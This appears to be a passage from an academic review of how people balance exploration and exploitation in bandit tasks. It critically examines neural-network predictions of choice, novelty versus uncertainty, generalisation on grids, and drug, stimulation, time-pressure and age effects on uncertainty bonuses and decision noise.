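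An accuracy of 76% does not mean that the other 24% of choices were random, because a model would also predict about half of any random choices correctly. Comparing short and long games is more informative. Networks given each player's identity were about two percentage points more accurate than separate logistic models in both short and long games. The networks captured some structure that the logistic models miss, but no more of it in long games than in short ones, so the difference in accuracy of about six points between short and long games remained.

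The difference appeared in people's first game, so it does not depend on practice. The networks predicted both short and long first games less accurately than the logistic model, probably because one game per person is too little training data. The difference was smaller for the networks only because their predictions for short games were so much worse. The table therefore doesn't support Luo and colleagues' interpretation that the smaller difference is a sign the networks recovered some hidden structure in long games.

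Repeated games can't reveal rules that depend on earlier games, so the researchers also trained recurrent networks that carried information from one game to the next. These networks gave the previous game little weight, between 2% and 25%, and long games were still harder to predict. But the networks carried over only the forced choices and their rewards, so they could have missed a habit based on what people had freely chosen in earlier games.

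A further network predicted all six free choices in long games. Its accuracy rose as fewer choices remained, consistent with the fall in decision noise in the original experiment. Even on the last choice, its accuracy was lower than in short games, but this may be partly because it relied on its own predictions of the earlier free choices.

Luo and colleagues say that the remaining difference does not by itself prove that the variability is irreducibly random, despite their paper's title, *Random Exploration is Random*. A network can learn only from the data recorded, and they did not measure where people looked, how they fidgeted, or how attentive, aroused or bored they were. Any of these could affect choices in a regular way and still look like noise. They propose recording eye movements, pupil size, heart rate and body movements to see how much more of people's choices becomes predictable.

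### Patterns in longer sequences of choices

Researchers using neural networks have found much more hidden structure in people's choices in restless bandits. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, analysed 862 people who played a four-armed task with drifting rewards in blocks of 150 trials. The best conventional model, which included forgetting and a repetition bias, correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to. A recurrent network predicted 68.3%. So at least 7.7% of all choices followed some pattern that the conventional model would have treated as noise or error.

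To find out what the conventional model was missing, the researchers replaced its parts with small networks, one step at a time. Replacing the delta rule and the repetition rule with flexible functions of the same inputs raised accuracy only to 60.8%, so the form of those rules was not the problem. Letting the update for one arm depend on the estimates for the others raised accuracy to 65.4%. Also giving the model a richer memory of past rewards and choices raised it to 68.3%, the same as the unrestricted network.

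People often tried all four arms in turn before returning to a favourite, a pattern that the simpler models did not capture. They did this about twice as often as players simulated from the version with flexible update rules. A softmax model would treat most of the choices in such a round as random exploration, although the player is checking the arms systematically. Some of these rounds may reflect an uncertainty bonus, which the conventional model did not include.

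People's sensitivity to reward also changed predictably. In the model with richer memory, it increased slightly after large rewards and decreased after small ones. When it was high, people were more likely to stay with an arm that had just paid well and to leave one that had paid badly. A model with a fixed temperature averages over these changes, so some of them appear as noise. This resembles Feng and colleagues' explanation for long games in the Horizon task, where reward also had less influence at some times than at others.

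The networks may have detected less structure in the Horizon task because people's choices there contained less of it. The first free choice comes after only four forced trials, which leaves little room for elaborate sequences. A restless bandit with 150 free choices gives people time to develop habits and search routines. We therefore can't assume that the share of noise that looks random in one task will be the same in another.

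The amount of data also limits what a network can find. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained separate networks on individual animals. The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from each animal to predict choices better than conventional models, and did worse with fewer. The people in Luo and colleagues' data played about 120 games each, so those networks had to learn mostly from what people had in common. A rule that only one person used could easily have gone undetected.

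Ji-An and colleagues got around this by training a large network on everyone's data, then training a small one to imitate its predictions for each person. This method predicted the choices of 918 people in a four-armed drifting bandit better than conventional models did. Networks with 5 to 20 units gave the best predictions in the human tasks, and networks with 50 units did about equally well, so increasing their size did not reveal more structure in the same data. More data might help, because the advantage of Eckstein and colleagues' recurrent network over the conventional model kept growing as they trained it on more people.

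Results from a much larger model are similar. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' behavior better than specialized models in all but one of the experiments they compared. It also predicted choices in a three-armed version of the Horizon task that was not in its training data, giving them a typical probability of about 0.66. The specialized model gave them 0.38, barely above the 0.33 expected from guessing, but it had transferred badly from other tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much structure a model designed for that task would have missed.

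## Novelty, simple heuristics and generalisation between options

A player may pick an untried arm to find out what it pays, which is the motive an uncertainty bonus describes. They may also pick it because it is new, because it resembles arms that have paid well, or because they are evening out their choices without any sense of how uncertain each arm is. Eckstein and colleagues' players may have evened out their choices this way when they tried all four arms in turn. In most bandit tasks an untried arm is new, rarely chosen and uncertain, so a fitted uncertainty bonus can reflect any of these influences.

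### Familiar options with unknown rewards

Novelty is how rarely a person has come across an option before, in any round. Estimation uncertainty is how unsure they are of its average reward now. The two can differ when an option keeps its appearance but its payoff changes. Suppose the casinos in a chain mark their slot machines with the same pictures, but each casino sets its own payoffs. A player who has seen the fox machine in other casinos will find it familiar in a new one, but will know no more about what it pays there than about a machine they have never seen.

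Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2022) based an experiment on this idea in *Novelty and uncertainty regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation*. Their preprint, *Novelty and uncertainty interact to regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation* (2021), describes how 32 people in a brain scanner made 18 to 23 choices in each of 20 casinos. Each casino had five machines, three with pictures from earlier casinos and two with new pictures, and players chose between two machines at a time. A machine paid one dollar or nothing, with a probability that stayed fixed throughout the visit. Players knew that nothing they had learned in one casino applied in the next.

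The researchers measured uncertainty as the variance of the belief about a machine's payoff probability, based on its wins and losses in the current casino. They measured novelty with a similar formula that depends only on how often the player has seen the machine anywhere. The table shows both measures for three machines, each with an estimated payoff probability of 0.5.

| Machine | Times seen in all casinos | Results in this casino | Novelty | Uncertainty |
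|---|---|---|---|---|
| New picture | 0 | None | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Old picture, untried here | 20 | None | 0.002 | 0.083 |
| Old picture, tried here | 24 | Two wins, two losses | 0.001 | 0.036 |

Only novelty can explain a preference between the top two machines, and uncertainty is almost the only difference between the bottom two.

### Novelty attracts, uncertainty repels

According to the fitted regression, when two machines looked about equally good, people chose a new one over a familiar one about 60% of the time, but chose the more uncertain of two familiar ones only about 44% of the time. A replication with 79 people found 56% and 46%. People therefore preferred new machines but avoided uncertain familiar ones, even though new machines are the most uncertain.

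At the start of a visit, some players favoured uncertain machines and others avoided them, with an average preference close to zero. As the visit went on, players increasingly avoided uncertain machines but increasingly chose new ones. The growing avoidance of uncertain machines makes sense, because information becomes less useful as the choices run out. But players who tried new machines to learn about them should have lost interest in those too.

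In *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave a children's version of the task to 122 people aged 8 to 27. In each of ten territories, a different creature hid coins in three places, and participants made 15 choices, each between two of the three. One place was new and the other two had appeared in earlier territories, 22 times on average. The experimenters explained that every creature had its own favourite places. The table shows what people chose when the two places had nearly the same estimated value.

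| Age group | Chose the more novel place | Chose the more uncertain place |
|---|---|---|
| Children (8–12) | 59.1% | 52.7% |
| Adolescents (13–17) | 59.1% | 48.9% |
| Adults (18–27) | 58.3% | 41.9% |

Novelty attracted all three groups equally, while avoidance of uncertainty grew with age. Uncertainty had no reliable effect on the children's choices in a regression (p = 0.28), so their 52.7% is not good evidence that they sought it. They did notice uncertainty, because they took longer to choose a place when they were less sure about it.

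Nussenbaum and colleagues suggest that children may have overlooked how little use new information had in such short rounds. This could explain why children and adults differed, but it doesn't explain why adults avoided uncertain places, because the right uncertainty bonus is zero, not negative, when information is useless.

A habit of repeating choices might explain part of the avoidance, because it can look like a dislike of uncertainty, as it can in restless bandits. None of the six models in the developmental study included such a habit, and neither did the models compared in the casino preprint, so the rise in avoidance with age could partly be a rise in repetition. Repetition is less likely to explain the preference for novelty, because that preference can also appear between two options that the player has not yet tried in the current round.

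### Familiarity as a gate

Both groups of researchers explain the opposite effects with a model in which uncertainty matters less when an option is new. Nussenbaum and colleagues write it as

value = estimated reward + familiarity × weight × uncertainty

where familiarity is one minus novelty. Of their six models, this one described adolescents and adults best, with an average weight of −0.15 in both groups. With the formulas as printed, a brand-new place has a familiarity of 0.92, which would hardly weaken the effect of uncertainty, so the researchers presumably rescaled the quantities before fitting. If novelty and uncertainty both run from 0 to 1, an untried place seen many times before has a value of about 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35, while a brand-new place keeps its 0.50.

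In this model, people can prefer the new place without liking newness, because they mark down the familiar place for being uncertain but don't mark down the new one. Nussenbaum and colleagues also tried adding a raised starting estimate for new places, but when they simulated players from that version, the fitting method almost always misclassified them as players with the gate alone. The adults' choices therefore can't show whether newness itself appealed to them. For children, the best model had a raised starting estimate and no response to uncertainty, but its lead over the gate model was small (a probability of 0.62 against 0.38).

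The casino model includes both the gate and a raised starting estimate, and it lets the weight on uncertainty change during a visit. This explains why new machines become more popular toward the end. Suppose a new machine starts at 0.55 and a familiar untried one at 0.50, and the weight falls from 0 to −0.2. The familiar machine's value drops to 0.30, while the new machine's stays at 0.55. The new machine becomes more popular because the alternatives are less attractive, even though the player's liking for new machines hasn't changed.

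Choices alone could not show whether novelty raises the expected reward or adds a separate bonus at the moment of choice. In simulations, Cockburn and colleagues identified the correct explanation only 54% of the time, barely above chance. They favour the first explanation because it better accounted for activity in brain regions that respond to reward. An older imaging study, *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, also found that a model fitted choices best when it gave new pictures higher starting values than pictures people had already seen.

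More recent work supports the claim that novelty attracts people whether or not it is useful. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), participants needed several steps to reach a monetary reward. They explored too much and were drawn to new parts of the environment even when this didn't help them. Based on the researchers' model, the pull appears to depend on how optimistic people are about finding something better. That would fit an account in which people expect more from new things, rather than enjoying newness for its own sake.

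### Choices that ignore what the player knows

Exploring by preferring anything new takes little computation, because the player only has to recognise what they have seen before. Picking at random takes even less, because it ignores everything known about the options. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* calls this value-free random exploration and models it with epsilon-greedy noise. To detect this noise, the researchers added a clearly bad option to a version of the Horizon task.

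Sixty people picked apples from trees and tried to get large ones. Before the first choice, they saw three apples from one kind of tree, one from another, and none from a "novel" tree. They also saw one apple from a low-value tree, whose apples came from a worse distribution. Each game offered three of these four kinds and allowed either one choice or six, and every game appeared twice. According to an earlier report on the task by the same group, *Dissociating different forms of random exploration* (Dubois, Habicht and colleagues, 2019), the low-value tree's average was one point below that of the worst other tree, and single apples varied with an SD of 0.8. With that much variation, the low-value tree could sometimes look as good as a better one, so choosing it did not always mean ignoring the evidence.

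Models can allow for this because they use the apples that people actually saw. In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, the best model combined Thompson sampling with epsilon-greedy noise and a bonus for the novel tree. It predicted held-out choices with 55% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. As in earlier studies, Gershman's hybrid rule beat UCB and Thompson sampling when the models lacked the two heuristics, but it lost this advantage once they were included. In the 2019 report, which compared models differently, UCB with the same two additions performed best. The evidence is therefore stronger for the heuristics than for either of the more demanding strategies, UCB and Thompson sampling.

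It is less clear that people ignore what they know in order to explore. They chose the low-value tree more often when they had six choices, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). More value-free noise should also make people less consistent when the same game comes up again, but consistency did not differ significantly between short and long games (p = 0.25). The fitted noise did not increase significantly overall either (p = 0.17), although the increase depended on participants' IQ. Part of the researchers' case against lapses of attention is that lapses should be equally common in short and long games, and these results weaken that argument. The researchers also found no difference in response times for value-free choices, which is some evidence against careless key presses.

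Novelty means something different in this task than in the casinos. A tree was "novel" if it showed no apples, so it was also the tree people were most uncertain about. A positive novelty bonus means that people valued going from no information to some information more than the model's measure of uncertainty implied. It doesn't show that they would prefer an unfamiliar picture to a familiar one with an equally unknown payoff.

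### How one reward changes the estimates of other options

In the tasks described so far, players learn nothing about one arm from the rewards of another. Outside the laboratory, people can often use their experience of one option to judge others. Someone who has a good meal at one noodle bar, for example, will have higher expectations of a similar one next door. When there are too many options to try, a player has to rely on such similarities.

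Gaussian process regression is a Bayesian rule for doing this. It starts with a belief about every option, including how strongly the rewards of any two options should go together. For tiles on a grid, researchers usually let this similarity depend on distance:

similarity = exp(−distance² / (2λ²))

The similarity between two tiles is 1 when they are the same tile and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. The length scale, λ, sets how fast it falls. When λ is 1, neighbouring tiles have a similarity of 0.61, and tiles three steps apart have a similarity of 0.01.

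After the player has seen a single reward, the belief about any tile on the grid follows from two formulas:

new mean = old mean + similarity × gain × (reward − old mean)

new variance = (1 − similarity² × gain) × old variance

The similarity is between that tile and the one the player clicked, and the gain comes from the Kalman filter. For the clicked tile, similarity is 1, so the formulas are the same as the filter's. For a very distant tile, similarity is close to 0, so the belief barely changes. Beliefs about tiles in between are partly updated. When there are several rewards, the rule also accounts for the similarity between the clicked tiles, so that two rewards from adjacent tiles don't count as independent evidence.

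Suppose the player starts with a mean of 50 and an SD of 20 for every tile, single rewards have an SD of 8, and the first tile pays 80. The table gives the resulting means, with SDs in parentheses.

| Length scale (λ) | Clicked tile | One step away | Two steps away | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.9 (7.4) | 53.5 (19.8) | 50.0 (20.0) | 50.0 (20.0) |
| 1 | 75.9 (7.4) | 65.7 (16.5) | 53.5 (19.8) | 50.3 (20.0) |
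| 2 | 75.9 (7.4) | 72.8 (11.5) | 65.7 (16.5) | 58.4 (19.1) |

A player with a larger λ expects more from the neighbours of a good tile and is more certain about them. The player can choose a tile by feeding these means and SDs into a UCB rule. With λ at 1 and a weight of 0.5 on the SD, the clicked tile scores 80, its neighbours 74 and a distant tile 60, so the neighbours are the most promising untried tiles. If the first tile had paid 20, the scores would be 28, 43 and 60, and the rule would favour a distant tile.

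### Searching grids for rewards

Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces*, tested this model in three experiments with 81, 80 and 80 people. The tiles formed a single row in the first experiment and an 11 × 11 grid in the other two. Nearby tiles had similar rewards. In the first two experiments the researchers generated the rewards, with λ set to 1 for "rough" environments and 2 for "smooth" ones. In the third, the rewards were real crop yields from fields of wheat, lemons and other plants. Some participants tried to collect as many points as possible, and others tried to find the best tile. On the grids, participants had an average of 30 choices for 121 tiles.

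The researchers compared 27 models. Most combined a learning rule with one of six ways of choosing. The learning rule either treated each tile separately or generalised between tiles with a Gaussian process, with or without a preference for tiles near the last one clicked. Three simple heuristics did not learn about the rewards of particular tiles. Generalisation with a UCB rule best described most people in every experiment (48 of 81, 60 of 80 and 47 of 80). On the two grids, the best-fitting version also included the preference for nearby tiles.

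The evidence for generalisation is strongest in the single row. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction), generalisation scored 0.29 there, while separate learning scored 0.09, or 0.21 with a preference for nearness added. On the grids, the preference for nearness accounted for much of the predictive accuracy. The next table converts the scores into the typical probability that a model assigned to the tile a person clicked.

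| Model | Generated grids | Crop-yield grids |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Separate learning and UCB | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Generalisation and UCB | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Nearness to the last tile only | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Separate learning, UCB and nearness | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Generalisation, UCB and nearness | 5.1% | 4.0% |

A rule that ignores rewards and only favours nearby tiles predicted people's choices better than generalisation without that preference. When learning with and without generalisation both included the preference, generalisation improved predictions by half a percentage point on the generated grids and almost nothing on the crop yields. It still described more people best, so its advantage is fairly consistent across people, but small. People may click nearby tiles because they expect similar rewards there, or just because moving the mouse a short way takes less effort.

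The median fitted length scale was 0.50 in the first experiment and 0.76 in the second, while the true values were 1 in rough environments and 2 in smooth ones. In the single row, people behaved as if the similarity between neighbouring tiles were 0.14, when it was 0.61 or 0.88. This suggests that they generalised too little. They also generalised about equally in rough and smooth environments, so the fitted length scale may reflect a habit more than an estimate of how smooth the current environment is.

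Wu and colleagues simulated players whose length scales were wrong by varying amounts. Players who generalised too little, because their length scale was too small, often did as well as players with the correct one, or better, especially early in a round. This is probably because a player who generalises a lot may avoid a whole region after one poor tile. In simulations on the crop yields, performance typically peaked at length scales within the range estimated for people.

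How far people's estimated length scales fall below the true value also depends on the model. Adding the preference for nearby options in the first experiment raised the median length scale from 0.50 to 0.96, almost the true value for rough environments, but this version of the model predicted choices less well.

The fitted uncertainty bonus was about half a point per point of standard deviation in all three experiments. Models without a bonus did clearly worse, so people did not simply click the tile with the best estimate. But the fits allowed only positive parameter values, so they could not have shown that anyone avoided uncertainty. In the first experiment, the bonus was also hard to recover from simulated data (the rank correlation between true and recovered values was 0.30, against 0.59 and 0.76 in the others). An untried tile is always both new and uncertain, and people treated novelty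 and uncertainty quite differently in the casinos, so a positive bonus on a grid may partly reflect a taste for new tiles.

### Later tests of the grid model

The model has held up when similarity isn't based on spatial distance. In *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, the same people searched for rewards in a spatial task and in one where options differed in abstract features. They generalised to the same degree in both, but in the abstract task their uncertainty bonus was smaller and their choices were noisier. This suggests that the task can affect the uncertainty bonus without affecting generalisation.

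In a grid task, *Searching for rewards like a child* (2018) found that children generalised less than adults and had a larger uncertainty bonus, but did not choose reliably more randomly. In the hiding-place task, Nussenbaum and colleagues found that children did not seek uncertainty, while adults avoided it. Children therefore valued uncertain options more than adults did in both tasks, although their absolute preference for uncertainty differed between the two.

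Meder, Sterf and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration*, tested the model on an 8 × 8 grid with two groups of people with Parkinson's disease, one on medication and one off it, and a comparison group with peripheral nerve damage. In all three groups, the model's predictions got worse when the researchers removed generalisation, removed the uncertainty bonus, or replaced softmax with epsilon-greedy noise. The last result shows that value-free noise can't replace softmax in a task with 64 tiles. It doesn't contradict the evidence from the apple task, because no version of the model combined the two.

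The comparison group also searched as the worked example predicts, staying close after a high reward and moving further away after a low one. Learning about each tile separately, with no preference for nearby tiles, can't produce that pattern. But all groups most often clicked a tile next to the last one, and none of the compared models had its own term for nearness. Any tendency to make short movements would therefore have counted as evidence for generalisation. Wu and colleagues' results suggest this could matter a good deal.

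In *Uncertainty quantification and exploration-exploitation trade-off in humans*, Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti (2021) question whether the model describes individual choices, even if it resembles people's searches as a whole. They propose checking whether another tile offered both a higher expected improvement and more uncertainty than the one a person clicked. If it did, a player who wants reward and information had no reason to make that choice, and they classify it as excessive exploration.

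The worked example shows why that label can mislead. After a first reward of 20, a neighbouring tile has a mean of 34.3 and an SD of 16.5, while a distant tile has a mean of 50 and an SD of 20. Both values are higher for the distant tile, so no positive uncertainty bonus could make the neighbour the best choice. Someone who clicks the neighbour anyway, because it is close to the mouse pointer, would count as exploring too much even though they passed up the more informative tile.

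## Interventions and age differences that separate bonus from noise

Fitting a model to ordinary choices often doesn't show whether a player picked an uncertain arm because of an uncertainty bonus or noise. Researchers can also change something about the player or the situation, for instance by giving a drug or shortening the time to choose, and see which fitted parameter changes. If one intervention lowers only the bonus and another changes only the noise, the bonus and noise probably depend on separate processes.

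To argue that separate processes control the bonus and the noise, researchers need one intervention that changes only the bonus and another that changes only the noise. If they found only that a drug lowers the bonus, a single process might still control both, and the experiment might measure the bonus more precisely than the noise. The second intervention makes that explanation unlikely.

### How the inference can fail

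Failure to detect a change is weak evidence that nothing changed. Several of these experiments tested about 25 people under two conditions. With that many people, an experiment has at least an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is about 0.6 times the standard deviation (SD) of the individual changes, or larger. Suppose the average change in a sample of 25 people is 0.5 SDs for the bonus and 0.35 SDs for the noise. The p-values would be 0.02 for the bonus and 0.09 for the noise. A researcher might then report that the intervention changed the bonus but not the noise, although the two changes are similar in size.

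The bonus and the noise are also both measured in points of reward, so giving reward less weight would raise both and could explain part of their increase in long Horizon task games. For example, a player might multiply each arm's estimated points by 0.2, add 1 for the less familiar arm, and feed the totals into a softmax. Measured in points, the bonus and the temperature are then both 1 / 0.2 = 5. The table shows what a researcher would find if the player changed.

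| Change in the player | Fitted bonus | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Gives half as much weight to information | 2.5 | 5 |
| Gives half as much weight to reward | 10 | 10 |
| Gives half as much weight to both | 5 | 10 |

If everything counted for less, as in the last row, only the noise would seem to change.

### Magnetic stimulation of the frontal pole

In their scanner study, Daw and colleagues found that the frontopolar cortex was more active during exploratory choices, but they counted any choice of a lower-valued machine as exploration. To find out which kind of exploration the area supports, Zajkowski and colleagues disrupted it on the right side with 600 magnetic pulses delivered through the skull in 40 seconds. These pulses can make the cortex underneath less excitable for up to 50 minutes. Participants then played 160 games of the Horizon task, which took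 about 43 minutes. In a control session at least five days apart from this one, they received the pulses at the top of the head. Twenty-five people provided complete data.

After frontopolar stimulation, people chose the less familiar arm less often in long games but not in short ones. The fitted bonus in long games fell by about 4.8 points, with a 99% probability that it fell. Decision noise showed no sign of changing in either long or short games.

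The evidence is weaker for the difference between long and short games, which is how the researchers define directed exploration. That difference fell by 3.1 points, with a 94% probability that it fell at all. In the simple counts of choices, the corresponding test gave p = 0.036. The researchers added participants to their original 16 after reviewers commented on the study, which makes a p-value close to 0.05 a little less convincing. The same test, run separately for random exploration, gave p = 0.28, which corresponds to an effect about half as large as the one on directed exploration, so the counts alone don't show that the two effects differ.

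It is also uncertain which brain area produced the effect, because the pulses spread to neighbouring areas and stimulating one area can change activity in others connected to it. According to *Cognitive load and prefrontal neuromodulation shape exploration, risk-taking, and information seeking*, the effects on exploration of electrically stimulating another frontal area, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, vary between tasks and stimulation methods, which is a further reason for caution.

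### Atomoxetine and noradrenaline

Atomoxetine, a drug for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, is the best-known candidate for an intervention that affects only noise. It blocks the reabsorption of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that makes neurons throughout the brain more responsive. According to one theory, a high baseline level of noradrenaline makes people's choices more variable and so helps them explore. In *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, 22 students took the drug in one session and a placebo in another, a week apart. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. About three hours after taking the pill, they played 120 Horizon task games with one, six or eleven free choices.

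The drug had no detectable effect on the bonus (p = 0.60). It changed how much noisier people became in longer games (p < 0.01), but in the opposite direction to the prediction. The table gives the increase in fitted noise, in points, compared with games that had one free choice.

| Games | Placebo | Atomoxetine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal information, six choices | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Equal information, eleven choices | 5.4 | 2.7 |
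| Unequal information, six choices | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Unequal information, eleven choices | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The increase in choice noise from short to long games was smaller under the drug in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the equal-information game with six choices, one of the two conditions in which a misjudged bonus can't make choices look noisy. Part of the overall effect came from slightly noisier choices under the drug in the shortest games, which makes that increase smaller even if choices in the long games are no more consistent.

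The researchers offer several explanations for the reversal. Participants had already done other experiments that day, so they may have been tired, and the drug may have made them more alert. Atomoxetine may also have strengthened brief bursts of noradrenaline instead of raising its baseline level. Only the noise changed, and that matters more than the direction of the change for whether bonus and noise are separate. But when a small study's result is the reverse of what was predicted, it is more likely than usual to be due to chance. Jepma and colleagues had earlier found no effect on exploration from reboxetine, another drug that blocks the reabsorption of noradrenaline. They used a restless bandit and gave the drug and the placebo to different people, which made an effect harder to detect.

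### L-dopa and haloperidol

The 31 men in Chakroun and colleagues' study played the four-armed restless bandit three times, a week apart. They took a different treatment before each session: L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine; haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor; and a placebo. The researchers expected L-dopa to increase both the bonus and the noise and haloperidol to reduce both.

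L-dopa lowered the uncertainty bonus and had no detectable effect on noise or on the tendency to repeat the last choice. It also reduced the share of choices in which people picked the most uncertain machine over the one with the highest estimated value, by 2.8 percentage points compared with the placebo (p < 0.001). Haloperidol changed none of the three parameters, perhaps because low doses can increase dopamine release as well as block dopamine's effects. Neither drug changed how much people earned or how often they switched machines.

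The model included a repetition term, so a stronger habit of staying with one machine is unlikely to explain the smaller bonus. Chakroun and colleagues also report that when their group refitted the choices from Daw and colleagues' original experiment, a model with both a bonus and a repetition term again described them best. This supports the idea that the original analysis missed the bonus because it lacked a repetition term.

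A change in learning is harder to rule out. The researchers fixed every quantity in the Kalman filter, including the size of the drift and the scatter of the rewards, and estimated only the bonus, noise and repetition for each drug. If L-dopa changed how people learned, the change could appear only in one of those three parameters. This is plausible because other studies have found that L-dopa strengthens learning from good outcomes. Someone who learned more from good rewards might return to a familiar machine sooner and so seem less interested in uncertain ones.

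Meder and colleagues reported that dopamine depletion increased directed but not random exploration in a grid experiment with people who had Parkinson's disease, a condition in which the brain loses dopamine-producing cells. This gives some support for the direction of the effect, and the agreement is more impressive because the two studies used very different tasks.

### Dopamine-related genes

Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras compared people with different versions of two genes. One, COMT, codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, mainly in the prefrontal cortex. The other codes for DARPP-32, a protein that affects how neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, respond to dopamine. They emailed 867 people who had published their commercial genetic test results, and 116 provided usable data on the task with safe and risky arms.

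People with the COMT variant thought to leave more dopamine in the prefrontal cortex had a larger uncertainty bonus. They were also noisier overall, but their noise did not depend more on total uncertainty than other people's did. The association with COMT therefore separates the bonus from uncertainty-dependent noise, but not from overall noise.

The DARPP-32 result is harder to interpret. People with two copies of the variant associated with a stronger dopamine response had a larger difference in slope between pairs of safe arms and pairs of risky arms. The paper calls this less random exploration, but it defines random exploration as the effect of total uncertainty on choice, and a larger difference in slope means a larger effect. The difference came mainly from more consistent choices between two safe arms, so these people may have remembered the exact payoffs better. Their uncertainty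 bonus was also smaller in the comparison of pairings, but not in the analysis that used the uncertainty calculated by the model (p = 0.56).

Studies of this kind, which pick a few plausible genes in advance, have often failed to replicate. Most common gene variants have tiny effects on behaviour, so a sample of 116 will usually miss a real effect, and a significant result is likely to be exaggerated or false. The COMT comparison also depended on only 27 people with the less common combination. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras say that the sample is small for genetics and that the results need replication. Still, the link between COMT and the bonus agrees with an earlier gene study by Frank and colleagues, and with a drug study in which blocking the COMT enzyme increased directed exploration. If that link is real, more dopamine may increase the bonus in the prefrontal cortex but reduce it in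 the striatum, where L-dopa is thought to have most of its effect.

### Time pressure

Changing the task avoids some of the uncertainty about what a drug does in the brain. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2022), 99 people played 40 rounds of a four-armed bandit online, with 20 choices per round. They had unlimited time in some rounds and 400 milliseconds per choice in others, where they earned nothing if they were late.

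The model adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's estimated value, multiplies the sum by a value weight, and then adds an amount for the arm chosen last. A lower value weight makes choices noisier.

| Parameter | Unlimited time | 400 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty bonus (per unit of SD) | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Value weight | 9.21 | 7.31 |
| Repetition bias | 1.58 | 1.91 |

Time pressure therefore lowered the bonus, made choices noisier and strengthened the repetition bias, so it was not a selective intervention. But the bonus and the noise moved in opposite directions, whereas both would have increased if people had only given less weight to reward, as in the earlier example. Multiplying the bonus by the value weight gives the influence of uncertainty itself on choice, which fell by about half, while the influence of estimated value fell by only about a fifth.

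The reaction times fit this explanation. People took longer to choose uncertain arms, and time pressure reduced this slowing. With unlimited time, they also tended to try relatively uncertain arms around the third choice of a round, but this phase almost disappeared under time pressure.

People's choices were less varied under time pressure, so "noisier" is partly misleading. They repeated choices more often, including poor ones, and some of this repetition seems to have contributed to the fitted noise. The arms also differed in how much their rewards varied, so the bonus could partly reflect a preference for variable rewards, as in the tasks with safe and risky arms.

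### A second task that loads memory

Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and Alexander (2019), in *Should we control?*, had 25 students remember nine digits while playing the three-armed task that Guo and Yu later reanalysed. After each free choice, the students saw one of the digits and had to report the one that followed it. The digits were in random order in the hard condition and ran from 1 to 9 in the easy one. The computer dictated the first six choices in each game, and the table shows the first free choice after them.

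| First free choice | Easy memory task | Hard memory task |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal information: the arm never seen | 47% | 34% |
| Unequal information: the better-looking of the two seen arms | 40% | 46% |
| Unequal information: the other seen arm | 13% | 20% |
| Equal information: an arm without the highest average | 27% | 37% |

When the memory task was harder, people chose the unknown arm less often and made more choices that looked random. In the fitted model, a lower weight on information accounts for both changes (p = 0.039), and the softmax parameter did not differ significantly (p = 0.94). Cogliati Dezza and colleagues conclude that the apparently random choices came from a failure to combine information with reward, not from more noise.

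The last row of the table is a problem for that conclusion. In equal-information games, people had seen each arm twice, so the model's information term is the same for every arm and cancels out. A lower weight on information therefore can't explain why people chose worse arms more often in those games. A change in noise is the obvious candidate. The fit may have missed it because each person made only 128 first choices and the estimates varied greatly between people.

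Other studies also suggest that memory load makes choices noisier. *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* reports higher fitted noise under load in a different learning task. In an experiment by Brown and colleagues, a higher memory load reduced directed exploration and increased random exploration. Memory load therefore seems to have much the same effect as time pressure.

### Larger rewards

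Larger rewards seem to make choices less noisy without changing the response to uncertainty, the reverse of atomoxetine's intended effect. In *The Effect of Reward Magnitude on Different Types of Exploration*, Shimomura and Morita (2024) used a version of the casino task that separates novelty from uncertainty. Each win let the player spin a bonus machine, which paid about 100 points in half of the blocks and about 20 in the rest. They predicted that larger rewards would reduce noise and increase uncertainty seeking.

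The 198 participants analysed made less noisy choices in the high-reward blocks (p < 0.0001). They also forgot earlier outcomes slightly more slowly, which suggests they were paying more attention. But they avoided uncertain options about equally in both kinds of block. The researchers had chosen a sample large enough to detect a small effect, so this null result is more informative than the null results in the drug studies.

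Noise fell by only about 11% when rewards were five times larger. The model measures noise relative to differences in the probability of winning, so noise would have fallen by 80% if it were a fixed number of points. People seem to have judged rewards mainly in relation to what the current block offered.

Shimomura and Morita originally planned to fit the two conditions separately and then compare each person's estimates. Many fitting methods pull individual estimates toward the group average, which makes people look more alike than they are and produces false positives when the estimates are compared with an ordinary test. After a reviewer raised this problem, they estimated the difference between conditions within the model instead, and their main results held.

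### Age

Age differences provide similar evidence. Somerville, Sasse and colleagues (2017), in *Charting the expansion of strategic exploratory behavior during adolescence*, tested 149 people aged 12 to 28 on a task that varied reward, information and the number of choices left. The tendency to seek information specifically in long games emerged during adolescence and then stayed level, while choices became noisier in long games by a similar amount at all ages. Part of the age difference in information seeking arose because adolescents valued immediate reward over new information.

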